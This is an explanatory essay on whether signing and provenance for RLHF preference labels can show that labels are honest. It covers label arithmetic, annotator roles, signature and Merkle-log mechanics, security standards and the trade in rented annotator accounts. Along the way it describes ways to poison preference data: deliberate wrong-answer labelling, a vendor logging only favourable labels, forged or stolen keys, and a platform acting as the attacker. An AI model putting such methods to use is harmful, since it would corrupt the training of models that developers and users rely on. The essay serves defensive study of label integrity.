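# Signed human feedback: what provenance can and cannot prove about the honesty of a label

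## How human feedback trains a model, and what makes a label true

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements. An annotator reads a model's two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. Developers store each choice as a preference label and use many thousands of these labels to train a language model to give answers that people find more helpful or less harmful. Whoever supplies the labels therefore has some influence over how the model behaves. Security guidance now calls for better records of where labels come from, and recommends digital signatures and provenance, which is a documented history for each piece of data. Only the holder of a secret key can compute a digital signature for given data, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.

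Signatures would have done nothing about one contractor who spoke to the news site 404 Media in September 2026. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) quotes this person, who has worked on models for various AI companies: "I either pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly". Otherwise, the contractor picked the worst output on purpose, as sabotage. The contractor was not sure this made much difference, since hundreds of other people rate prompts too. This is one anonymous account, in an article mostly about contractors who let AI do their work, so it doesn't show how common such conduct is. But if the platform had signed every one of those labels, each signature would have been valid, because the contractor's account did submit that choice and nobody changed it afterwards.

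### From a pair of answers to a trained model

How much harm a bad label does depends on how it is used in training. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the simplest version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in four steps. Annotators rank a model's outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Where several people have ranked the same output, the developers combine their rankings, for instance by majority rule. The developers use the results to train a reward model, which can score any output, including those no person has seen. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the main model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model but train on the same kind of label.

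Annotators in a comparison task supply choices and no scores, so something has to turn choices into numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. If the reward model gives answer A the score s(A) and answer B the score s(B), the probability that an annotator prefers A is

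P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

where e is about 2.718. Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of zero gives a probability of one half, and adding ten to every score changes nothing.

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. From this gap of 1, the formula predicts that annotators prefer A with probability 0.73. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the recorded choice, and the training procedure shifts the scores to reduce it. If the recorded choice is A, the penalty is 0.31 and the scores move slightly further apart. If it is B, the penalty is 1.31 and the scores move closer together, with a shift 2.7 times as strong (0.73 against 0.27). The higher the probability the reward model gives to the correct choice, the more a false label shifts the scores, because the formula treats an unexpected label the same way whether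 it is true or false.

With many labels on the same pair, the gap settles where the predicted probability equals the share of labels for A. If 80 of 100 annotators choose A, the gap is ln(80/20), or 1.39. If 20 of the 100 instead behave like the contractor and choose at random, while the other 80 split as before, A gets about 74 votes and the gap falls to 1.05. If the 20 always pick B, the worse answer, A gets 64 votes and the gap falls to 0.58. Random choices can shrink the gap but on average cannot reverse it, whereas 38 people deliberately picking the worse answer would reverse it in this example. So the contractor's doubt about making a difference is reasonable for one person among a hundred honest ones. In real datasets, one person can have more effect because a pair often gets only one label or a handful.

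### Three links between a judgement and a record

The contractor's labels went wrong before they reached any database. Splitting the path from a person's judgment to the training data into three links helps show where.

A developer stores each label in a feedback record with the prompt, both answers, an annotator identifier and the time. The record has *integrity* if it matches what the annotator submitted. The label is *sincere* if it matches a judgement the annotator actually made, and *accurate* if that judgement matches what the developers want the label to measure. A label is truthful if it is both sincere and accurate. A signature is evidence of the record's integrity and of which key signed it, but not of the label's sincerity or accuracy.

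Bad labels fail at different points along this path. A careless annotator submits a label without judging the answers, so the label isn't sincere, and there is no judgement to be accurate or inaccurate. The label may still pick the better answer, as a coin flip would half the time, which is one reason carelessness is so hard to see in any single record. In a strategic misreport, the annotator knowingly departs from their own judgement in order to change the resulting model. That judgement may be excellent, because someone who picks the worst output on purpose first has to work out which output is worst.

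Sycophantic labels are harder to classify because "sycophantic" covers two kinds of conduct. An annotator may honestly prefer an answer because it flatters or agrees with them. If the task was to judge correctness, that label is sincere but quite possibly inaccurate. An annotator may also think one answer is better but choose the other because the client seems to want it. That label is insincere, at least on most views of the annotator's job. In all these cases, the record can match the submission exactly.

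### The same gap in computer security

None of this would have surprised people who worked on data integrity in the 1980s. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that computer security had concentrated on secrecy, the military's problem, and neglected what businesses most need, data free of fraud and error. Their paper led to a workshop that autumn. Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) reprint the paper and the discussion in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

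One of Clark and Wilson's rules requires a periodic check that the data is valid, and the working group that examined the rule found that it involves two tests. For a firm's stock records, one test is whether the figures balance. This tests internal consistency, and a computer can do it alone. The other is whether the figures match a count of the items in the storeroom, which tests external consistency and requires a person to do the counting. Clark and Wilson used the word "integrity" for both. The narrow sense of the word, in which a record need only match its submission, covers only internal consistency. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity* (Ruthberg and Polk, 1989) summarises a later paper in which Clark and Wilson concluded that a computer system can only preserve integrity once somebody has checked the data against the outside world.

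The working group's example of a keypunch operator typing data into a machine fits annotation almost exactly. One can check whether the operator entered the data correctly, but testing whether the operator received the right information requires drawing a wider boundary around the system. A signature on a preference label provides only the first kind of check.

To keep records consistent with the outside world, Clark and Wilson relied mainly on separation of duties. Different people handle different parts of a transaction, so no one person can falsify the records and still keep them consistent with each other. In purchasing, for example, different employees request the goods, place the order, receive the delivery and authorise payment. The working group regarded having two people do exactly the same thing as a weak form of this, and having them reach the same result by independent routes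 as a stronger one. Clark and Wilson added that conflicting motives help. By that standard, asking a second annotator to label the same pair is the weak form, because two bored people who work for the same client at the same piece rate may well agree for reasons that have little to do with the answers.

Clark and Wilson also recognized that some data has no obvious external equivalent to check it against. They gave the example of weather and election forecasts, whose integrity is difficult to discuss until time has passed and they can be compared with reality. They suspected that their model works best where an external reality is part of the context. Preference labels look like a worse case than forecasts, because for many pairs of answers there is nothing external to check and no later date when the right choice becomes known.

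### Accurate about what?

A label can be accurate only if there is something for it to be accurate about. Coyne argues that developers have used annotators in three different roles, often without saying which.

On the *extension* model, annotators stand in for the designers, who lack the time to judge every case, and should choose as the designers would. On the *evidence* model, annotators supply independent evidence about a fact, such as whether a stated medicine dose is correct, or about what a community thinks, such as whether its members find a phrase offensive. On the *authority* model, annotators have some standing to decide how the system should behave because they represent the wider population. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". Each role has its own rules for choosing, checking and overruling annotators.

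| Role | What the label should match | Whom to choose | Suitable checks | Can designers overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers' own judgement | People likely to judge as the designers do | Agreement with the designers' answers, or among annotators | Yes, freely |
| Evidence about a fact | The fact | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement among annotators | Only after weighing it as evidence |
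| Evidence about a community | The views of that community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither kind of agreement | Only after weighing it as evidence |
| Authority | No outside standard | A random, representative group | Neither kind of agreement | Not freely, since the judgement is partly binding |

Published work mixes these roles. In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI acknowledged that its researchers were aligning the model to their own preferences, and it picked annotators partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. Coyne classes this as extension. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement, which Coyne classes as evidence. Neither case fits its category exactly. Anthropic's team also discussed hard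 cases with its workers in a chat channel, which made their evidence less independent. OpenAI's general instructions asked for outputs that are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but annotators cannot tell from that whether to apply company policy, their own sense of those words or the standards of some community. Coyne suspects that such vagueness partly explains why annotators so often disagree.

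The choice of role can decide whether a label is true. One of Coyne's examples is whether it is offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music. Suppose an annotator compares answer A, which quotes a line from a song in full, with answer B, which blanks out the slur. The annotator finds A offensive and sincerely picks B. Suppose also that company policy is to quote accurately, but most people in the relevant community would rather not see the slur. The label is then true as evidence of what the community finds offensive, but false as an extension of the designers' judgement, because the designers would have chosen A. They can overrule the annotator without hesitation.

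If most people in the annotator's community do not mind the word, the choice is false as an estimate of the majority view. It is still a true report of one member's view, which is all that a poll needs. As an exercise of authority, the label is a vote, and it is not true or false in that way because there is no outside fact for it to match. The remaining questions are whether the annotator cast it sincerely and had the standing to cast it. Coyne thinks that a lone annotator has no such standing, and that a group gains it by being a random or representative sample and, probably, by the developer's consent to take its judgements as binding. Contractors whom a company selects for agreement and dismisses for disagreement do not obviously qualify, and Coyne calls the combination of authority and extension flatly inconsistent.

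The role also determines what counts as a dishonest label. An annotator who sets aside a personal view and picks what the client would want is doing the job properly under extension, but falsifying the data under the other two models. So part of what people call sycophancy has no fixed meaning until the developer specifies the annotator's role. A record that holds only the prompt, the answers, the label, an identifier and a time omits that role, so two annotators could answer different questions in good faith and produce signed records that look alike.

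Coyne proposes splitting annotation by subject and using a different role for each: evidence for factual accuracy, mostly extension for tone, and authority for political controversy. This would cost more, and it leaves open how to weigh the parts when they conflict. The roles can also converge. If the designers simply want to follow the community's standards, annotators who extend that wish should report what those standards are.

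### Answers with no opinion behind them

All three roles presuppose that the annotator has a judgement to give. In *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research to question whether this is always so. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question at different times often gave answers so weakly related that many of them seemed to have answered without holding an opinion. Later researchers found that adding an "I don't know" option to a survey changes the results greatly. An annotator who must choose between A and B doesn't have that option.

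Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotation responses into four types. A *non-attitude* is an answer with no preference behind it, and they would exclude it or give it less weight. A *constructed preference* is formed on the spot from whatever stands out, so it might change with the wording or the day. It carries some information, and they would treat it with caution and improve how the question is asked. A *measurement artifact* comes from a failure of the task, such as an annotator misreading the instructions. A *genuine preference* tends to stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings, and they would train on this type. An annotator who gives a non-attitude may have read both answers carefully and told no lie, but the label still isn't sincere, because the annotator had no judgement for it to match.

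They drew their evidence from two datasets that allow comparisons between ratings by the same person. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had the same 100 people rate 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100.

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same annotator had scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

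These striking cases are weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the researchers classified only cases where the scores had already diverged. Their broader figure, that the typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of similar pairs, deserves less weight because it compares prompts, and replies to the same prompt can differ in quality. When the researchers required identical replies as well as identical prompts, the number of conflicting pairs fell from 135 to 65. In a robustness check, the rate of conflict also stayed at 54 to 55 per cent whether the prompts were loosely similar or identical, which suggests that the rate mostly reflects something other than people contradicting themselves.

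PluriHarms tests the effect of wording with three pairs of prompts that a single researcher judged to make the same request in different words. In 71 per cent of the comparisons on those pairs, an annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other. In 17 per cent they were more than 30 points apart. In the most extreme case, one annotator gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for instructions to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. Inattention could explain some of this inconsistency, but not all of it. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the content and phrasing.

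### What happens when the inconsistent annotators go

According to the paper's abstract, removing highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points out of 100, though both figures need explanation.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each annotator's ratings vary within a theme, such as child harm, and divided that by how much the same person's ratings vary across random sets of prompts. They split the annotators at the median of this ratio. The more consistent half gave ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by only half that, about 6.6 points.

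To reach each verdict, they repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority view, with 50 as the threshold for "harmful". Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The headline figure seems to be the sum of these counts, 28 of 150 prompts, or 18.7 per cent. Filtering in the ordinary sense, keeping only the consistent annotators, changed 17 verdicts, or about 11 per cent.

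Eleven per cent is still a large share to depend on which annotators are kept, but the figure would probably be lower with ordinary data. Li and colleagues designed PluriHarms to include many borderline cases, where verdicts change easily, and aimed 64 per cent of the prompts at the middle three of eleven harm levels. The dataset also contains ratings of prompts, whereas most RLHF labels compare answers.

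The less consistent annotators were also more lenient, with a correlation of −0.65 between the inconsistency ratio and the average harm rating. Plain noise should not make people more lenient on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues take this pattern as a sign of bias that standard noise models handle poorly. But part of the correlation could come from how they measured consistency. Prompts on the same theme can differ widely in severity. An annotator who gives 95 to anything that mentions children, without reading further, varies little within that theme and looks consistent, while one who carefully separates a mild question from a vile one looks inconsistent.

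Even a better measure would not show which verdict is right, because harm ratings have no answer key. A flipped verdict shows only that the result depends on who is asked. Filtering also cannot supply a preference the annotator never had, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether filtering leads to better reward models. They also point out that consistency checks cannot catch an annotator who consistently applies the wrong standard, for example by reading "helpful" as "informative" when the designers meant something broader.

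The effect of filtering also depends on the annotator's role. Under extension, dropping people who judge inconsistently is ordinary quality control. Under authority, it would be like expelling the more lenient half of a legislature for voting inconsistently. Li and colleagues make the opposite assumption to Ghafouri and colleagues, treating disagreement among annotators as a sign of differing values. They found some systematic differences; for example, people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings. But annotators' traits explained only 2.3 per cent of the variance in ratings, or 6.9 per cent with interactions between traits included. A small figure was to be expected because most of the variance lies between prompts, and it is compatible with both real differences in values and answers that reflect little real opinion.

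Consistency checks with enough repeated pairs would expose the 404 Media contractor's random choices, because the answers would conflict. But when the contractor picked the worst output on purpose, the same pair would tend to get the same answer each time, so a test for stable preferences would rank those labels among the most reliable in the set.

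## What a signature on a feedback record proves

Signing can protect labels after annotators submit them, though it would not have stopped the 404 Media contractor. Before training, a label may pass through the platform's database, a vendor's export and the developer's storage, and anyone who can write to one of these could change the label. If a pair of answers has only one label, changing one letter reverses what the reward model learns from the pair.

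### One label, from click to training run

Suppose annotator 217 reads two answers to a question about a medicine dose and clicks "A better". The platform first finalizes the contents of the feedback record. The record should hold the prompt, answers, label, identifier, time, a unique number and the version of the instructions. It also has to hold the order in which the answers appeared, because labelling tools often shuffle them to cancel out any habit of picking the one on the left. If the software loses track of the shuffle, it records "A better" for somebody who preferred B, and every later step preserves the error.

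The platform writes these fields in a fixed order and encoding, then computes a hash, a short fingerprint of fixed length. The format must be fixed because even one extra space would change the hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash, and finding two records with the same hash would take around 2^128 attempts. The platform then signs the hash with a secret key, either its own or the annotator's.

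An example with small numbers shows how the check works. Computers store the letter A as 65 and B as 66. Suppose a toy hash adds up the codes of all the characters in the record, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, and that the record with "A better" gives 13. In RSA, a signature scheme from the 1970s, the public key could be the numbers 55 and 3, and the secret key the number 27. The signer raises 13 to the power 27 and divides by 55, and the remainder, 7, is the signature. Anyone can check it by cubing 7 to get 343 and dividing by 55, which leaves 13, the same as the record's hash.

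Suppose an intruder changes "A better" to "B better". The record's toy hash rises to 14, but the signature still yields 13, so the check fails. To hide the change, the intruder would need the signature 9, because 9³ is 729, which leaves a remainder of 14. Calculating 9 directly takes the secret number, but with numbers this small anybody could find it by trial and error, which is why real RSA keys run to more than 600 digits. The toy hash is also too simple, since swapping two letters leaves the sum unchanged. With SHA-256, any such change alters about half of the hash's 256 bits.

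The signed record still needs a reliable date. The time written inside it comes from the platform's clock, and the platform could write any time it wanted. So the platform sends the hash to a time-stamp authority, a separate service that signs the hash together with the current time. C2PA (2025), an industry coalition that sets standards for signed histories of images and other media, uses such stamps to show that exact data existed at a given moment. The stamp sets only a latest possible date, so annotator 217 might have clicked an hour or a month earlier.

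The records then go into an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no edits or removals. The log is usually a Merkle tree. For four records with hashes h1 to h4, the log software hashes h1 and h2 together, hashes h3 and h4 together, and then hashes the two results together to get a single value, the root. To prove that record 3 is in the log, the platform supplies h4 and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. A checker who has record 3 can use these to compute the root and compare it with the published one. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of a million labels needs only 20 hashes.

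When four more records arrive, the new root is the hash of the old root together with the root of the four new records. If the platform has deleted or edited record 3, the left half of the tree no longer produces the old root. Somebody outside the platform can detect the change only if they kept the old root, because otherwise the platform could rebuild the whole log and sign it again.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes the same kind of tree for the documents in a training corpus. An auditor can use it to confirm that one document belongs to the corpus without seeing the rest. For the 15 million documents in the paper's sample entry, the proof takes 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. Preference labels need an extra precaution, because someone who knows every other field of a record can hash it with "A better" and with "B better" and see which hash is in the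 log. Adding a long random number to each record prevents this.

Finally, the developer exports the labels for a training run, computes a root for the export and signs it. Before training starts, software recomputes the root, checks the signatures and stops if anything does not match.

### What the checks catch and what they miss

| What happens to the label | Does a check fail? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
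| Someone flips it in a database | Yes | The intruder lacks the signing key |
| Someone attaches the signature to a different pair of answers | Yes | The signature covers the prompt and both answers |
| Someone enters the same signed record ten times | Yes | Every record has a unique number, and the software checks it |
| Someone deletes it from the log | Yes | An outsider kept an earlier root |
| The platform never logs it | No | Unless the log lists tasks before annotators answer them |
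| A thief signs it with a stolen key | No | Until the owner reports the theft |
| The platform invents it | No | Whenever the platform can sign for its annotators |
| The annotator chooses at random | No | None |

The unlogged label may be the most tempting of these for a vendor, because every record that reaches the client is authentic. Suppose that annotators are evenly split between a client's answers and a competitor's. The vendor collects two labels on each pair but logs only one, choosing a label for the client's answer whenever it has one. Both labels go against the client only a quarter of the time, so the client wins 75 per cent of the logged comparisons, although nobody lied or deleted an entry. Logging each assignment before the annotator sees it would expose the missing answers as gaps, but the vendor could still choose which prompts and annotators to use.

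Under Sharif's proposal for signing model outputs, the owner of a compromised key withdraws it and publishes a notice, and everyone must then reject whatever the key signed. Applied to annotation, that rule would discard months of honest labels along with the thief's. If the records also have independent time stamps and the time of the theft is known, the developer can keep those stamped before the theft.

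What a valid signature proves depends on who holds the key. If the key exists only on annotator 217's own device, a valid signature shows that someone used that device or a copy of the key, though the annotator may have rented out the account. This arrangement also gives the annotator some protection, because the platform cannot forge that person's signature without the key. If the platform holds the annotators' keys, or signs everything with its own key, a valid signature shows only that the platform vouches for the record. The platform could invent labels, or change a label between the click and the signing, and every check would still pass. Promptfoo's catalogue of attacks on AI systems includes *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, a preprint on the case where the platform itself is the attacker. The entry notes no independent reproduction of the result, but the threat needs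 little demonstration when one party both collects and signs the labels.

### Who asks for signed feedback

The most official request comes in *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its best practices are mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

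The agencies name RLHF data among the datasets to sign. They want quantum-resistant signatures, which a large quantum computer could not forge. This rules out RSA. Whoever changes the data should sign the change, so a reviewer who overrules annotator 217 would add and sign a revision, and the original would stay on file. The agencies also recommend keeping a signed append-only ledger and signing data when it enters a developer's systems. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, they tell the developer to abort the run and audit the whole database.

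All of this applies to datasets, though, and a developer could comply by signing one file that holds a million labels. That signature would make later changes to the file detectable, but it would not reveal earlier changes or tie any label to a person.

The guidance gives two definitions of integrity, which resemble the split Clark and Wilson's readers found in the 1980s. The broad one is the degree to which people can trust data because of its origin, history and conformity with business rules. The other, for data in transit, is that nobody has changed the data unexpectedly. Signatures serve the second definition. For false content, the agencies recommend other measures, including anomaly detection, fact-checking and regular audits of training data, but they are much less specific about these. They name an encryption standard and a certification for storage devices, but they call the filtering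 of inaccurate and malicious data an active area of research and say it is currently impractical to prescribe precise methods, particularly at the scale of the web. They also suggest that buyers ask data suppliers to certify that their systems are free from *known* compromised data, which a vendor that employed the 404 Media contractor could do in good faith.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit best known for its lists of common web security flaws, makes a more detailed request that covers individual labels. Its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is a catalogue of 191 testable requirements in 12 chapters, written by volunteers and sorted into three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and level 3 is for critical infrastructure and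 other high-value targets. OWASP recommends at least level 2 for most production systems.

In March 2026 the project amended two requirements in section 1.3 of the standard, which covers labelling, to include preference data. Under requirement 1.3.1 (level 1), labelling platforms already had to have access controls and audit logs. The amendment added that the dataset must keep the annotator's identity, so that a developer can trace every preference pair to a specific, verified human at any stage of training. Requirement 1.3.2 (level 2) mandates hashes or digital signatures on annotation data, and the amendment extended it to RLHF preference pairs. Two other level 2 requirements were unchanged. Under 1.3.3, audit logs must make tampering evident and platforms must prevent unauthorised changes. Under 1.3.4, platforms must redact, anonymise or encrypt sensitive information in labels.

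The "or" in requirement 1.3.2 matters because a hash proves less than a signature. Anyone who changes a record can compute a new hash for it, so a hash stored next to the record catches accidental changes but not those of a competent intruder, unless another copy of the hash is kept where the intruder cannot write. A hash also doesn't show who made the record, whereas a signature identifies a key. A developer could therefore meet 1.3.2 with hashes and 1.3.1 with an unsigned column of names, and a person with write access could alter both.

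An auditor can test all four requirements by inspecting systems. None of them requires checking whether annotators read the answers, so a platform whose annotators click at random could pass. OWASP's catalogue covers security controls, so the omission is not an oversight, but a buyer might easily read "a specific, verified human annotator" as a statement about quality. The wording quoted here dates from March 2026 and may have changed in version 1.0, now the latest stable release, which OWASP has locked while work proceeds on version 1.01. OWASP also warns that requirement numbers can change between versions, so a contract that cites 1.3.2 should name the version.

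Sharif's proposal has much less standing. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that Sharif submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Internet-Drafts last at most six months, and the IETF allows people to cite them only as "work in progress". This one expired on 2 October 2026. It does not mention preference labels. Sharif also acknowledges that its signature scheme is not quantum-resistant, so the March 2026 version would not satisfy the NSA guidance either.

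A signature can easily make a bare assertion look like proof. Sharif's draft lists as a threat that a provider may claim, without cryptographic proof, that its data meets quality or licensing criteria. The draft's remedy is a signed statement with fields such as "all_licensed", set to true, and a count of documents that a poison screen flagged, set to zero. A valid signature shows that the provider made those claims and that nobody has edited them, but the provider could have typed "true" without checking any licences. Similarly, a signed field called "annotator_read_both_answers" would not prove that the annotator had read both answers.

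### Signing in practice

No leading AI laboratory or annotation company appears to have published an account of signing individual preference labels, though some may sign them privately. Some publicly documented tools do related jobs. According to Sharif, the open-source signing system Sigstore covers finished model files but not the origin of training data, and CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for listing a model's components, provide documentation without cryptographic checks. Label Studio, a labelling tool that supports side-by-side comparison of answers, advertises exports with fields for data provenance and model version, to simplify compliance reports. Those fields could be included in a signed record, but without a signature anyone with the file can edit them.

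Without public examples, nobody outside these companies can say how often signature checks on preference data fail, or whether they have ever caught a flipped label. For now, the case for signing rests on the mathematics of signatures and on experience with other kinds of data.

### What standards bodies say about truth

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has a format for signed digital credentials such as degrees and employee cards. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2024), the candidate version of that format, states: "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein." *Verification* establishes that a credential is an authentic and current statement by its issuer. *Validation* is the decision whether to rely on the claim for some purpose, and the specification leaves the means of validation to whoever receives the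 credential.

In the running example for verifiable credentials, a university certifies that Pat is a former student. An employer who verifies the credential still has to trust the university, but has decent grounds for that trust. The university keeps records, other people saw Pat there, and selling false degrees would put the university's reputation at risk. The recipient of a preference label has far less evidence that it is honest. Only the annotator knows whether they read both answers, and nobody can repeat that reading, whereas anyone can rerun a program that graded an answer automatically. Verifiable credentials could still help with choosing annotators. A developer who wants doctors to check medicine doses could ask for a degree signed by the medical school, which would be a sensible issuer for that claim.

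C2PA's disclaimer goes further, stating that its signed histories, called content credentials, "do not provide value judgments" about whether the history itself is true. A valid credential shows that the history is well-formed, that nobody has tampered with it, and that its signer is on a list of trusted signers. Even "created with this tool on this date" is the signer's claim, and it may be mistaken or made up. The same caution applies to the time, instructions and annotator's identifier in a feedback record, as well as to the label. The NSA guidance's passage on content credentials quotes a similar warning that a consumer cannot tell from such metadata alone whether content is "true".

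According to C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, content credentials can help prevent data poisoning, in which an attacker adds malicious data to a training set or modifies data already there. Preference labels are vulnerable to both attacks. Signatures expose modification by anyone without the key. They also block additions from outsiders, but not from an annotator who has a valid key and wants to poison the data.

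### Why a valid signature leaves the odds where they were

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the disclaimers exact. Suppose that 80 per cent of the labels in a batch are careful, meaning that the annotator read and judged the answers, and 20 per cent are careless. The odds that a given label is careful are then 4 to 1. After a new piece of evidence,

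new odds = old odds × P(evidence if careful) / P(evidence if careless)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more often the evidence turns up with careful labels than with careless ones.

A careful annotator and a careless one who press the same button send the same label, and the software signs both. The probability of a valid signature is 1 in each case, so the likelihood ratio is 1, the odds stay at 4 to 1, and the developer's probability stays at 80 per cent. If signing fails for one record in a hundred, regardless of care, the ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.99, which is still 1. The software computes the signature from only the record and the key, so the signature cannot add any information about the annotator's attention.

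Unlike a signature, a hidden question with a known answer is a check that careful labellers are more likely to pass. Suppose the question has two options, and that 95 per cent of careful labels pass and half of the careless ones pass by luck. The likelihood ratio is 1.9, so the odds that a passing label is careful rise from 4 to 1 to 7.6 to 1, or about 88 per cent. In a batch of 1,000 labels, 760 of the 800 careful ones pass and so do 100 of the 200 careless ones, so 760 of the 860 that pass are careful. The developer loses the other 40 careful labels. A second signature would not change the 88 per cent figure, but passing a second, independent check of the same strength would raise it to between 93 and 94 per cent.

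The same arithmetic strongly favours signatures as a check for tampering. Suppose an intruder without the key flips 2 per cent of the labels at random. Every untouched record verifies and practically no altered one does, so the chance that a verified record has been altered falls from 2 per cent to almost nothing. The gain in correct labels may be small. If 75 per cent were right before the attack, 74 per cent are right after it, and discarding the records that fail restores the 75. Checking signatures matters more against a targeted attack, which is also more likely. An intruder who concentrated on a single topic could reverse what the model learns about it while altering very few records overall.

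A signature can also protect evidence of whether a label was made carefully. Suppose 80 per cent of the labels in a batch are careful, and 5 per cent of careful labels and 40 per cent of careless ones arrive within five seconds. A label that arrives that quickly then has a one in three chance of being careful. That estimate relies on the recorded time, and the signature only guarantees that nobody has lengthened the time since the signing. Similarly, if annotator 217 has judged carefully in 95 per cent of past tasks, the developer should start from 95 per cent for 217's next label instead of the batch's 80. The signature helps to establish that the label is 217's, but somebody had to compile the track record by other means.

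The likelihood ratio stays at 1 only while careful and careless labels are equally likely to be signed, and being asked to sign might change how people behave. Suppose signing is optional, and annotators sign 90 per cent of careful labels but only 60 per cent of careless ones, because careless annotators would rather not leave a trace. A signed label then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the chance that it is careful rises from 80 to about 86 per cent. If the platform makes signing compulsory, the ratio returns to 1, though the batch as a whole may improve because some careless people leave or start to read. Careful annotators may also refuse to sign judgements that a client might hold against them, and if they sign less often than careless ones do, a signature becomes a mild reason for doubt.

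## Who really made the label

OWASP wants developers to be able to trace every preference pair to a specific, verified human, but a signature identifies only the key that made it. To link that key to a person who judged the answers, a developer also has to establish that a real person enrolled, that the same person holds the account now, that this person did the task, and that the judgement was their own. An ID document and a face scan at sign-up support only the first of these claims.

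| Claim | Checks that support it | How it can still be false |
|---|---|---|
| A real person enrolled | ID document, tax number, live face video | The person used somebody else's details |
| That person holds the account now | Repeated face checks, a signing key on the person's own device | The owner passes the check, then hands over the work |
| That person did this task | Records of the work session | A helper sits beside the owner |
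| The judgement was their own | Time taken, signs of copying, questions about the choice afterwards | The person repeats a chatbot's choice and reasons |

These claims can fail separately, so a check for a false identity can easily miss a false label, and vice versa. Suppose annotator 217 rents their account to a retired pharmacist, who compares two answers about a medicine dose and picks the right one. The person who enrolled didn't do the task, but the label is truthful. Now suppose 217 keeps the account, pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its choice. The person who enrolled did the task on their own account, but the label isn't sincere.

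### The trade in verified accounts

Annotation platforms recruit worldwide and pay local rates, so an account from a rich country is worth more than one from a poor country. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters posed as buyers and owners of accounts to investigate the resulting trade. People use Facebook and WhatsApp groups to trade accounts for Outlier, which the data company Scale AI runs, and for similar services such as Prolific and CrowdGen. Some sell an account outright, while others keep it, let someone abroad do the work and split the pay.

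One seller asked the reporters for $70 for an Outlier account that supposedly paid $35 an hour. The reporters paid, then paid another $30 when asked, and gave up when the seller demanded $50 more. They never received the account. A working account at that rate would earn back its price in two hours, so $70 may be a better guide to the price of a scam than to the price of an account. Another seller offered access to an Indian account for $25. When the reporters offered workers 40 per cent of a rented account's earnings, one applicant replied that the owner of a Canadian account already paid 50 per cent.

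The size of the trade is harder to establish. One WhatsApp group had about 1,000 members, and a dealer in it boasted of preparing ten new accounts a day. A man who said he managed a team in Kenya complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* identified at least 100 Facebook groups that offered real or fake training accounts, and Facebook removed about 40 of them. Its reporters also saw internal records of Scale AI's efforts against such fraud, which included restrictions on users from some countries. These figures describe advertising, boasts and enforcement, so they don't show what share of labels came from traded accounts. Probably only the platforms could work that out.

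AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be sure that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. A spokesperson did not answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification before accessing work. The spokesperson added that the company also uses behavioural signals and fraud detection, and deactivates accounts where necessary. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier told the reporters that the company had started banning significantly more people.

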